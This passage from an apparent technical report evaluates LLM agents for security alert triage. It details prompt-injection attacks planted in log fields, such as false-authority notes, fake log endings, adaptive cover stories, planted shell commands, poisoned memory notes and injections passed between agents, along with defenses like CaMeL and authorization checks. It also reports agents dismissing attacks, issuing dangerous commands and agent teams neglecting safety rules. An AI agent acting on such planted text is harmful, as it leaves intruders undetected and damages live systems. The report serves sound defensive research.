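independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. These figures come from language questions on which people often disagree, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people was treated as correct. The correlation between models on security alerts could be higher or lower.

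The same thing happens on questions with firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a wrong answer sometimes won the vote. Models that got a question wrong usually picked the same wrong option.

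According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. If this continues, voting will help less as models improve.

Choosing models for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared deliberately diverse groups of models with other equally capable groups, and the diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a very hard exam. But the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer there, and got slightly fewer right. In triage, such disagreement could be a useful reason to escalate.

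Different models will still make the same mistake if they rely on the same incomplete evidence. In AIDA's second scenario, the Strategist searched for a web address that an intruder had requested only once during a scan. It found only the original alert, and all three agents agreed to dismiss that alert. A search for all activity from the same source at that time might have revealed the scan. A second agent is therefore more useful if it runs its own searches than if it only votes on the first agent's results.

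### Agents that follow each other

Communication can also make agents' errors more alike. Tsegai and colleagues cite studies in which agents conformed to earlier answers, moved towards wrong conclusions during debate, and passed on an early mistake through shared notes. These studies used general reasoning tasks, but the same could easily happen in triage. If the first agent writes "routine maintenance" in the case notes, the next may look for the maintenance record instead of signs of an intruder.

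Decentralized teams are the most exposed because they depend on discussion to reach agreement. The simplest precaution is to have each agent record its decision before it sees the others'. If the decisions differ, the agents can then exchange evidence, and code can escalate the alert if they still disagree. Agreement reached after a discussion shouldn't count as several independent decisions.

AIDA takes part of this precaution by hiding the Strategist's reasoning from the Adversary, but the Adversary still receives the proposed decision and the Strategist's confidence. Hiding both until the Adversary has made its own assessment would be easy to test.

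### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Teams of agents can behave in a way similar to diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group are sometimes slower to help in an emergency because each expects someone else to act. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical rules less well. Team members focused on narrow subtasks and overlooked rules that applied to the whole project.

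Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*. In their main experiment, Claude models built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between missing cases and exceeding the budget, much as security teams choose between missing attacks and using more of their analysts' time.

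A single agent usually favored catching more sepsis cases, while a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model, often favored saving money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. Capability doesn't explain the pattern in general, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on a second task, recommending news articles.

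Agents in the teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. The next table shows how many more sepsis cases other arrangements caught than the ordinary team, averaged across models, and how much of that gain these three behaviors account for.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
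|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (may be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. The safety document was a specification that the manager gave every programmer before they started. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program. Srinivasan and colleagues think it made the agents more cautious in their own parts, which would explain why it worked well together with the lead.

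Several other remedies did not work reliably. The researchers tried having agents review each other's work, either generally or specifically for safety, requiring them to report concerns to the manager, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. It seems to matter that one agent has both the responsibility and the power to fix the problem.

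The explanation is less certain than the remedy. On the news task, the three behaviors consistently accounted for the gap only with Opus 4.7. The language model that labeled the behaviors was told beforehand how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. All the models came from Anthropic, and the agents were building software rather than investigating alerts.

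When agents divide the triage of an alert, they can miss an attack that leaves only weak signs in each source of evidence. For example, one agent might check the login records, another the network traffic and a third the files on the laptop. Each might find something slightly odd, decide that it isn't serious enough to mention, and report no clear sign of an attack. The orchestrator would then receive three reassuring summaries and dismiss the alert.

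One agent should therefore be responsible for the decision to dismiss. It should be able to read the original records, not just the summaries, order more searches, and escalate even if every other agent disagrees. All the agents should follow a short written standard for what evidence a dismissal needs. AIDA's Judge comes close to this role, though with GPT-4.1 it never used its ability to request more evidence.

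### When to add an agent

A SOC should start with one agent that has clear rules for evidence and good search tools. Another agent is worth trying if it will gather evidence the first one lacks, or if its errors are likely to be different. It should stay only if it saves more than it costs:

Lm + cr > k.

Here m is the number of missed attacks the new agent prevents each day, r is the number of analyst reviews it saves each day, and k is its daily running cost. L is the cost of a missed attack, and c is the cost of a review. If the new agent causes more missed attacks, m is negative, and if it causes more reviews, r is negative.

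AIDA's two reviewing agents would pass this test in the invented SOC, as long as they rarely canceled a correct escalation. They don't catch more attacks, but if they canceled false alarms at the rate seen in the full test, they would save about 300 reviews a day. Those reviews are worth about $12,000, while the extra tokens would cost about $1,000.

Replacing Direct-Prompt with a system in which any of the five approaches can escalate would fail the test. It would prevent almost three misses a day, worth about $29,000, but the additional reviews would cost about $56,000. If L were $30,000, the change would be worthwhile even with the cost of running four more approaches, so a SOC should repeat the calculation with a range of prices.

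The number of agents is not a useful target. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) found in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that agent teams building websites used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. But the total number of tokens, which the user pays for, rose with every increase in team size. Each agent also gives hostile text another way to spread through the system.

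If a single agent with the same token budget does as well as the team, the SOC should keep the single agent, because it has fewer hand-offs where evidence can get lost.

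## Limiting what hostile text in the evidence can do

SOC agents, whether they work alone or in a team, have to read attacker-written text, such as the URLs and user-agent strings in the attackers' web requests. Any of this text can contain a prompt injection.

A SOC can't skip a suspicious log field the way an email assistant can skip a suspicious message with little harm, because the field may be the evidence. When someone tries to break into a database through a web form, for example, the proof is the text they typed into the form. Planting a message for the model also takes the attacker no extra effort. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that one web request can carry both the attack and the message, and the server logs both.

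### Who writes each field

Attackers control some fields more than others. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) separates the fields that a cloud provider derives itself from those that the client supplies. The table applies the same distinction to a SOC's logs.

| Field | Who determines its contents | Room for a planted message |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the event, name of the detection rule | The defender's software | None |
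| Source address, account that logged in | The server, though an attacker can choose the machine or the stolen account | Very little |
| Attempted username, web address, browser name, file name, command line | Whoever sends the request or runs the program | Plenty |
| Description of a change, reason for emergency access | Whoever fills in the form, including an intruder using an employee's account | Plenty |

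The division holds only while the defender still controls the machine that writes the log. An intruder who has taken over a server may be able to forge everything it reports.

Manivannan and Alharthi recommend that software limit the length of client-supplied fields, escape special characters in them, and mark them as data before a model reads them. They also recommend that code linking events use only the provider's fields. Their prototype, which investigates visits to decoy storage areas set up to attract intruders, follows only this last rule, and they consider the others a precondition for real use. A decoy that accepts uploads gives intruders more places to plant hostile text.

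### Planted text on three analyst tasks

Pandey and Bhujang tested four kinds of planted text on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

- Orders tell the model to ignore its instructions.
- False authority is a note that claims to come from someone senior and vouches for the activity.
- Imitation formatting makes it look as though the log entry has ended and a verdict already exists.
- Fake encoding presents an order as if it were encoded data.

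Each condition had 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them attacks. Software added the planted text to one attacker-writable field in every attack entry. The model then labeled the entry, summarized it or recommended a response. An attack on the model succeeded if the model labeled the entry "benign", left out or played down the intrusion in its summary, or recommended doing nothing.

The researchers compared three simple defenses with no defense. "Marking" puts tags around each field and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. The other two combine marking with either a filter that replaces suspicious phrases or a short list of answers that the output must fit. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of the two kinds of hostile text that worked best.

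| Task and planted text | No defense | Marking | Marking and filter | Marking and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Label, imitation formatting | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summary, false authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summary, imitation formatting | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Response, false authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Response, imitation formatting | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

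Orders never changed a label, and they spoiled at most 15% of summaries. Fake encoding never worked. Since the model almost always recognized the intrusion in those entries, the planted text probably caused most of the failures in the table, rather than the model's general weakness.

Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. When the hostile text used imitation formatting and there was no defense, the model rarely called an attack benign, but in 96% of cases it omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. A monitor that only looked for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these cases.

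Pandey and Bhujang rank fixed answers as the strongest defense because they cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. But that average includes two kinds of text that hardly work, and a real attacker would choose the kind that works best. If we take the most successful text for each task, the average success rates are 68% with no defense, 43% with marking, 26% with the filter and 30% with fixed answers. The gap between the last two is too small to rank them, and neither result would be acceptable in a SOC.

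### Newer models and fixed strings

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) seems to contradict these results. Canale simulated a large company's computer systems and had two newer models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, decide which alerts to close. Each model received up to 25 events per alert, facts about the people and machines involved, and an instruction to treat every field as data.

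Canale compared each case with and without planted text, which came from a fixed set of strings, mostly orders to the model. When half of the fields an attacker could write to contained such text, flash-lite encountered it in 13 cases and Gemini 4 encountered it in 7, and neither closed a case because of it. When all of those fields contained it, the text made flash-lite close one case but keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of the text, which it treated as a sign of malice.

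The models are part of the explanation, since Gemini 4 is two years newer than gpt-4o-mini. The tasks also differ. Pandey and Bhujang's model judged a single log entry, so one forged note made up a large share of its evidence. In Canale's test, the model saw the note alongside other events, as well as records that the attacker had not written.

The choice of hostile strings also matters, and the studies largely agree on this. Strings that gave orders failed in both studies. Canale's fixed set contained little like the false claims of authority that worked on gpt-4o-mini, though it included some imitation formatting.

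The samples are also small, so zero successes in 13 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 21%, and zero in 7 with up to about 35%. About 10% of verdicts changed between runs anyway. Canale calls fixed strings a weak test.

### Attackers who adapt

In a stronger test, Canale used another model as the attacker. This model wrote text for the fields an intruder could control, was told only whether the alert had been closed, and tried again.

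| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases | 46 | 28 |
| Closed with no planted text | 19 | 4 |
| Of the rest, closed after one try | 6 of 27 (22%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| After four tries | 10 of 27 (37%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| After eight tries | 15 of 27 (56%) | Not tested |

The successful texts were cover stories, not orders to the model. They made the intrusion look like approved, routine work. An instruction to treat every field as data doesn't help against a cover story, because the model already treats the story as data and accepts it as accurate.

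A rule in code let the model close an alert only if the model was at least 90% confident and the detection system had rated the risk below 0.9. The rule cut the attacker's success rate against flash-lite from 56% to 30% after eight tries, and against Gemini 4 from 17% to 8% after four tries. With no attacker, it added 4.6 false alarms a day for flash-lite.

Real attackers rarely learn the verdict of a SOC's model, so this test may give them too much help. Failed attempts are also risky, because more than 80% of them led the model to call the case malicious. But an attacker can rehearse on a different model. Canale took the texts written against the two Gemini models and tried them on a small, specially trained model that the attacker had never queried. The small model closed 5 of 34 attack cases with no planted text, and 11 when the attacker could choose among the old texts.

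Flash-lite mistakenly closed 19 attack cases with no planted text in the evidence, and planted cover stories added 15 more. A SOC that completely prevented prompt injection would still have most of these errors.

### Agents that can run commands

Planted text can do more than change a verdict if the agent can act on it. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models tools for investigating cloud systems and planted commands in the logs, for example as a supposed fix for an error. The test software intercepted every command before it ran. Shah tested each model five times on each of 32 planted texts.

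The models' first dangerous command was an exact copy of the planted one in anywhere from 0% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). For Claude Opus 4.6, the larger of the two Anthropic models, the figure was 8.8%. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, but a buyer can't assume that a larger model, or one from a trusted supplier, will resist planted commands.

Recognizing planted text did not always stop a model from issuing dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the text in 72% of runs and never copied a planted command, but it issued a different dangerous command in 19%. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed the obviously malicious part of a planted command and issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system if the test software had executed it.

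Telling the models to investigate without fixing anything lowered the rate to 2% or less for seven of them, but Llama still copied the planted command in 30% of runs. The read-only credentials recommended earlier for investigation tools would have blocked the command in every case. They still can't stop hostile text from misleading an agent into a wrong verdict, because the agent can dismiss an alert without running a dangerous command.

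### Marking, filtering and fixed answers

Marking adds only a few tokens per field, so a SOC has little reason to leave it out. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, it reduced the success rate of false-authority attacks on labels from 68% to 15% but barely helped against imitation formatting. Escaping the field's contents addresses that weakness more directly, because it keeps them from being mistaken for the end of a log entry.

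Filters have a more serious drawback because they may delete evidence. A command line with its suspicious words removed is hard to investigate. Filters are also easy to evade. Shah ran the planted texts through commercial detectors, and Microsoft's flagged 1 of 32 while Google's flagged none. Amazon's did not inspect tool results. The detectors recognized the same texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log format, so scanning each field's value separately may help. Detectors of this kind are unlikely to catch a cover story, because it contains no instruction.

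When a filter finds an instruction to an AI model in a username or browser name, code should escalate the alert rather than clean the text and continue, because ordinary visitors hardly ever write such instructions. An attacker could exploit this rule to flood analysts with escalations, so software should group escalations that share a source.

Limiting the model to a fixed set of answers keeps planted text from reaching the next reader. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that a summary can pass a hidden instruction on to a person, who may follow it. But analysts lose the explanation, and the model can still choose the wrong answer. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, false claims of authority changed more labels with fixed answers (33%) than with marking alone (15%). They suggest that a forged note changes more decisions when the model has to pick from a short list. A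 better format for triage would have the model give a verdict and the identifiers of the records that support it, and code would retrieve those records for the analyst.

### Fixing the plan before reading the evidence

The defenses above still let a model choose its next step after reading hostile text. *SPA* (2026) describes plan-first defenses, in which a model commits to its steps before it reads anything untrusted.

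*DRIFT* (2025) has a planner list the tools a task should need, in order, along with a checklist of the values each call may use. If a user asks for a flight from Paris to London, planted text can't change the destination to New York, even though the agent would still be calling the right tool. Likewise, planted text couldn't steer a triage agent from the account it is investigating to another. The drawback is that real investigations often lead to another account.

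*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which labels data by its origin. Once untrusted data is in the planner's input, code blocks the planner from taking consequential actions. In triage, almost every investigation contains attacker-writable text, so an agent under this rule could rarely dismiss an alert if dismissal counted as consequential. To avoid such blocks, FIDES lets the planner store untrusted data in variables without reading it, and a separate model without tools can extract specific facts from those variables.

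CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the idea furthest. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the parts of the system. For the accountant's login at 2:40 a.m., it could work as follows:

1. A planner, which is a language model, receives the task and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program looks up the device, the address and the mailbox history, and says what to do for each possible result.
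2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It makes the tool calls and stores the results in variables. The planner never sees them.
3. If the program needs to extract a fact from free text, such as which mail program a browser name refers to, it passes the text to a quarantined reader. This is a model with no tools, and it can only return a value to the program.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Any value calculated from others inherits their records.
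5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy for that tool. A SOC's policy might refuse a dismissal that depends on text supplied by the client.

An instruction planted in the browser name cannot add a step to this program, because the planner never reads it and the reader that does has no tools. For this to hold in a SOC, the planner must receive only the alert fields that the defender's software filled in, not the full text, which may contain an attempted username or a command line. Tool descriptions also need protection, and *SPA* mentions a system called ACE that extends the separation to them.

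### What CaMeL costs

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted instructions. Because the benchmark covers those settings, the result offers little direct evidence about SOC work.

Later tests also found that CaMeL blocks attacks, but it completed fewer tasks in them. In a June 2026 comparison, *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL to the same benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran the banking tasks with newer models. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack and completed 37.5% of the tasks. With the checks off, it completed about twice as many, but some attacks succeeded. The tests used different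 models and settings, so the drop from 67% doesn't mean that CaMeL became worse.

Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each agent in a team with CaMeL but left the policy checks off. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, this lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the attacks that still succeeded all crossed from one agent to another. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which the researchers attribute partly to the benchmark using fixed attacks.

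The extra model calls also add delay, which Tallam and Miller estimate can exceed ten seconds when the reader has to process ten emails. Somebody has to write and maintain a policy for each tool. The planner needs an exact description of each tool's output in advance, because it must write code to handle results it will never receive.

For investigations, the biggest loss is flexibility, because a planner that can't see results has to anticipate them. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models.

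A compromise is to let the planner see only results that cannot contain a message, such as a count, a yes or no, or an entry from a fixed list, and revise its plan from those. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that such restrictions often lower performance or require a custom workflow for each task. This is less of a problem in triage, where the same types of alert recur thousands of times, so it is worthwhile for a SOC to build workflows for the common ones.

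Tracking where data came from can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL marks a variable as depending on a secret only when the program changes it on the branch that runs. A program can therefore reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, and the unmarked variable passes the policy check. Their system closes this kind of gap with a machine-checked proof. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

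### False evidence in a sound plan

In both of those attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent took the steps it was supposed to take. Garby and colleagues note that three other systems, including CaMeL, ran into similar cases, and they regard this as a limit of the whole approach.

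Garby and colleagues divided the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests into two groups. In 97 of them, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan would never contain, so planning in advance was normally enough to stop the attack. In the other 47, the plan already contained the call the attacker wanted. Triage has this second problem on every alert, because the plan always includes a way to dismiss the alert, which is what an intruder wants. The intruder only has to supply evidence that leads the agent to dismiss it.

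Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and the agent clicks it because its plan includes dealing with cookie notices. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code, and having a second model check the first. They also built an attack on the weaknesses of each check. One attack changed the page's code, and the other changed the image's pixels.

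A SOC can limit the effect of hostile text better than most because it keeps records that an outside attacker can't write to. Suppose an alert about a command has a 10% chance of being an attack. Nine in ten legitimate maintenance jobs mention a ticket number, and an attacker who knows this always includes one. Seeing a ticket number then multiplies the odds of an attack by 1/0.9, which raises the probability slightly, to 11%, so a model that treats the number as evidence of legitimacy is wrong.

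Looking up the ticket provides stronger evidence. Suppose the ticket system contains an approved job for that machine and hour in 90% of legitimate cases but only 1% of attacks. A match then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.01/0.9, and the probability falls to about 0.12%. That is low enough to dismiss the alert, given the earlier costs of $40 for a review and $10,000 for a missed attack.

A claim in a field that an attacker can write to should never justify dismissing an alert by itself, although it can suggest what to look up. Code can enforce this by requiring every dismissal to cite at least one supporting record from a system the suspected attacker couldn't have written to. The rule is weaker against an intruder who has an employee's account and can file tickets, so the record should also show who approved the work. The workflow will also escalate some harmless work that nobody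 recorded.

Evidence from several systems makes a false story harder to maintain. Canale's complete system spreads suspicion from one account or machine to others connected with it, so an attack usually raises more than one alert. In tests of the adaptive attacker on seven attacks, Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but each time another alert remained that the attacker could not influence. Seven attacks are too few to show that this protection always works.

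### Stored notes and past cases

Many agents save notes about finished cases and retrieve them when a similar alert arrives. This can avoid repeated searches, but text planted in one alert can also end up in the notes and be retrieved in later cases.

Suppose an intruder sends a harmless scan containing text that claims it is a vendor's security test. The agent dismisses the alert and saves a note that scans from this network are vendor tests. Weeks later, a real attack arrives from the same network. Its log entries contain no planted text, so filters for such text find nothing. In the invented SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, a note that matched 1% of them would influence 100 decisions a day until someone removed it.

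There is little direct evidence about this risk in SOCs. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviews 116 papers up to April 2026. One attack, MINJA, used only ordinary queries to insert false entries into an agent's memory, with a 98.2% success rate. That rate does not measure how often the entries changed a later decision. Another study found that planted entries could redirect what an agent did on other tasks. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that build up across sessions, so a vendor's good score on prompt injection is not evidence that its agent's memory is secure.

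The safest memory stores as little free text as possible. A saved case can consist of the alert type, the record identifiers, the verdict and the name of the analyst who confirmed it. If a note has to include text from a log, software should keep the label identifying who wrote that text, because unlabeled text will look like the agent's own knowledge when the agent retrieves it.

The agent's notes about harmless activity should also expire, and the agent should write them only for cases a person has confirmed. It can use a note to decide what to search for, but it should still need a current record to dismiss an alert. The log of each decision should list the notes the agent retrieved, so that if one turns out to be false, the SOC can find and reinvestigate every alert it affected. These measures reduce the time that memory saves, and nobody appears to have measured by how much.

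### Testing with an attacker who learns

Fixed tests go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that injected instructions would fool an undefended model 92% of the time, but the real rate was 0%. A SOC should therefore test the exact model and prompt it uses, and repeat the test whenever either changes.

Large-scale human testing finds weaknesses even in strong models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Real attempts are not independent,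 and in a SOC each failed attempt may raise an alert, but a low rate per attempt can still understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

A SOC can run its own test in two stages. It first runs each recorded attack through its workflow several times without planted text, to learn how often the verdict changes by itself. It then adds each kind of planted text, including cover stories, and compares the results case by case to see which fields and tasks are weakest.

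In the second stage, a model or a hired tester rewrites the planted text after each failure, up to a fixed number of tries. The tester should know how the defenses work, since a determined attacker may find out. Shah cites a 2025 study of eight defenses in which attacks adapted to the defenses got past all of them. The SOC should record the share of attacks that disappear from the analysts' queue after one, four and eight tries, and separately record the attacks that the system misses when there is no planted text. It should also measure how many false alarms the defenses add on harmless alerts.

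## Containing a compromised agent in a team

When hostile text misleads one agent in a team, the harm can spread because that agent's output becomes input for the others. An agent is compromised if an attacker controls or strongly influences its output, whether through planted text, a false note in its memory or a break-in to the machine that runs it.

### Where a team assumes trust

Suppose a SOC has four agents respond to an alert about an infected laptop:

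- The investigator searches the logs and has read-only access.
- The orchestrator assigns the work and proposes a response.
- The reviewer approves or rejects the proposal.
- The responder can disconnect machines and disable accounts.

An intruder plants text in a log that leads the investigator to name the company's backup server as the source of the infection. The investigator has the fewest permissions of the agents and can't disconnect anything. But the orchestrator reads its report and proposes disconnecting the server, the reviewer finds the proposal consistent with the report, and the responder, which has the most permissions, carries it out as the intruder wanted. Security engineers call the responder a "confused deputy", a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

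The team assumes trust at five points:

| Hand-off | What the receiver assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Logs to investigator | The text is only evidence | An attacker wrote part of it |
| Investigator to orchestrator | The report matches the records | Planted text misled the investigator |
| Orchestrator to reviewer | The request contains only the orchestrator's own instructions | It repeats text from the report |
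| Reviewer to responder | The reviewer examined this exact action | Someone forged the approval, or it covers a different action |
| Case notes to all four | Every entry is true and current | A compromised agent wrote the entry, or someone has withdrawn it |

Common frameworks for building agents do little to check these assumptions. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), current frameworks have no standard trust model for messages between agents. They also often lose track of where an instruction came from as agents pass it on, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026).

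*SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works, describes attacks in which the input is allowed, the intermediate task looks reasonable, and the final action is within the requester's authority. Because each step looks valid by itself, the violation shows only when someone traces the whole chain.

Dividing the work can also hide its purpose from the agents that carry it out. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave harmful browser tasks to GPT-4o. A single agent completed 10% of them, while an orchestrator with two specialists completed 38%. The specialists received small steps, such as clicking a button or filling in a field, which looked harmless in isolation. Most teams in the study were more vulnerable than a single agent, but an orchestrator that checked the result after every step completed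 only 3% of the browser tasks. The attacker here was a malicious user rather than a compromised agent, but a responder that receives only "disconnect this server" also has difficulty judging the purpose of the instruction.

Some of the agents may belong to other companies, such as a supplier whose agent sends findings to the SOC. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a compromise can then spread into an organization through a route the organization can neither see nor control. The SOC should treat such findings like a log field that an attacker can write to.

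### When every agent is protected but the team is not

CaMeL has an agent write its plan before it reads untrusted text. When Peters-Gill and colleagues applied it to every agent in a team, a few attacks still crossed from one agent to another.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. A user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, and the database contained a planted instruction. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans, because neither planner read the data. But the orchestrator's program put the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planner treats such messages as requests from its user. The notification agent then added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. They call this "boundary laundering",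 because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction at the boundary between two agents.

They also prove that protecting each agent individually rarely protects the whole team. They want the team to have control-flow integrity, meaning that every tool call belongs to a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. The theorem covers teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent calls the agents below it as tools. It assumes that a request can make any agent use any of its tools and either return the result or use it in a later call. Under these assumptions, individual protection is enough only if the team has a single agent or none of its tools returns untrusted data.

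The proof starts with an agent that has an untrusted tool. If the agent has another agent below it, some request will make it pass the tool's result down as part of an instruction. If it has only an agent above it, some request will make it return the result upward, and the agent above can then include that result in a second instruction to the first agent. In both cases, untrusted text reaches a planner.

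A SOC's investigator has to read untrusted text, so no realistic SOC team meets the condition. The theorem shows only that at least one request leads to the failure, not that everyday requests do. Based on the reported percentages, boundary laundering succeeded in about nine of 4,745 attempts across five models. But those attacks came from a fixed set, and an attacker targeting the hand-offs would probably succeed more often.

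The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's planner can read the instruction but not the data, which arrives in named variables. Software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result, and the variables keep labels showing where their contents came from. In the incident-response team, the orchestrator could send "disconnect the machine named in the variable `target`", and no log text would reach the responder's planner.

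With multi-CaMeL, none of the 4,745 attacks succeeded. It lowered the success rate on multi-step professional tasks by an average of 3.2 percentage points beyond the drop from protecting each agent, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The drop from nine successful attacks to zero is small, but all nine used boundary laundering, which the design rules out if the software tracks the data correctly. Multi-CaMeL has the same tracking gap that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL, so some data may go unlabeled.

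The contents of `target` can still be wrong. If the investigator names the backup server, the responder will disconnect it, even though the responder never reads any hostile text. Peters-Gill and colleagues also saw agents return data for the wrong period. The agent above used that data without noticing the error because its plan was already fixed. The proof also doesn't cover shared case notes or agents that message each other freely, both of which are common in incident response.

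### Checking the action instead of the reviewer

An authorization check is a rule in ordinary software that decides whether a requested action may run, regardless of what the agents have concluded. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a team much like the example. A plain-code Supervisor passed each task to a Researcher that retrieved information, a Validator that approved or rejected the action, and an Executor that could change a database of emails.

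Before acting, the Executor required two things:

1. A signed token from the Validator, valid for one task and one use.
2. Permission from a separate policy, which received only the proposed action and the data it would affect.

The Judgment Bypass Rate is the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the attack got past the Validator's review. The Unsafe Action Rate is the share of unsafe tasks that ran. The table also gives the share of legitimate tasks that the team blocked.

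| Attack | Authorization check | Judgment Bypass Rate | Unsafe Action Rate | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned shared memory | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Poisoned shared memory | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Forged approval in a document, with Observer | On | 4.2% | 0% | 7.4% |

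In the memory attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals in every trial, so the 100% bypass rate is built into the experiment. They wanted to test whether the Executor would still block unsafe actions after the Validator had failed. With the check on, no unsafe action ran.

They also gave the attacker the key for signing tokens and tested each requirement alone. The policy stopped every unsafe action, and the token stopped none. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the action, not that the action is allowed. Tokens should still help against an attacker without the key, but the experiment didn't test that.

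The perfect score reflects the design of the test more than the effectiveness of policies in general. One version of the policy copied the labels that defined which tasks were unsafe. The other was a list of permitted actions written without the labels, but it matched them on all 60 tasks. In a SOC, disconnecting a server may be right in one incident and disastrous in the next, and a policy that checks only the action and its target can't always distinguish the two cases.

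In the attack with a forged approval, the Validator rejected every unsafe task, but the suspicious text also made it reject about half of the legitimate ones. That could help an intruder during incident response, because a team that refuses to disconnect an infected laptop leaves the intruder in place.

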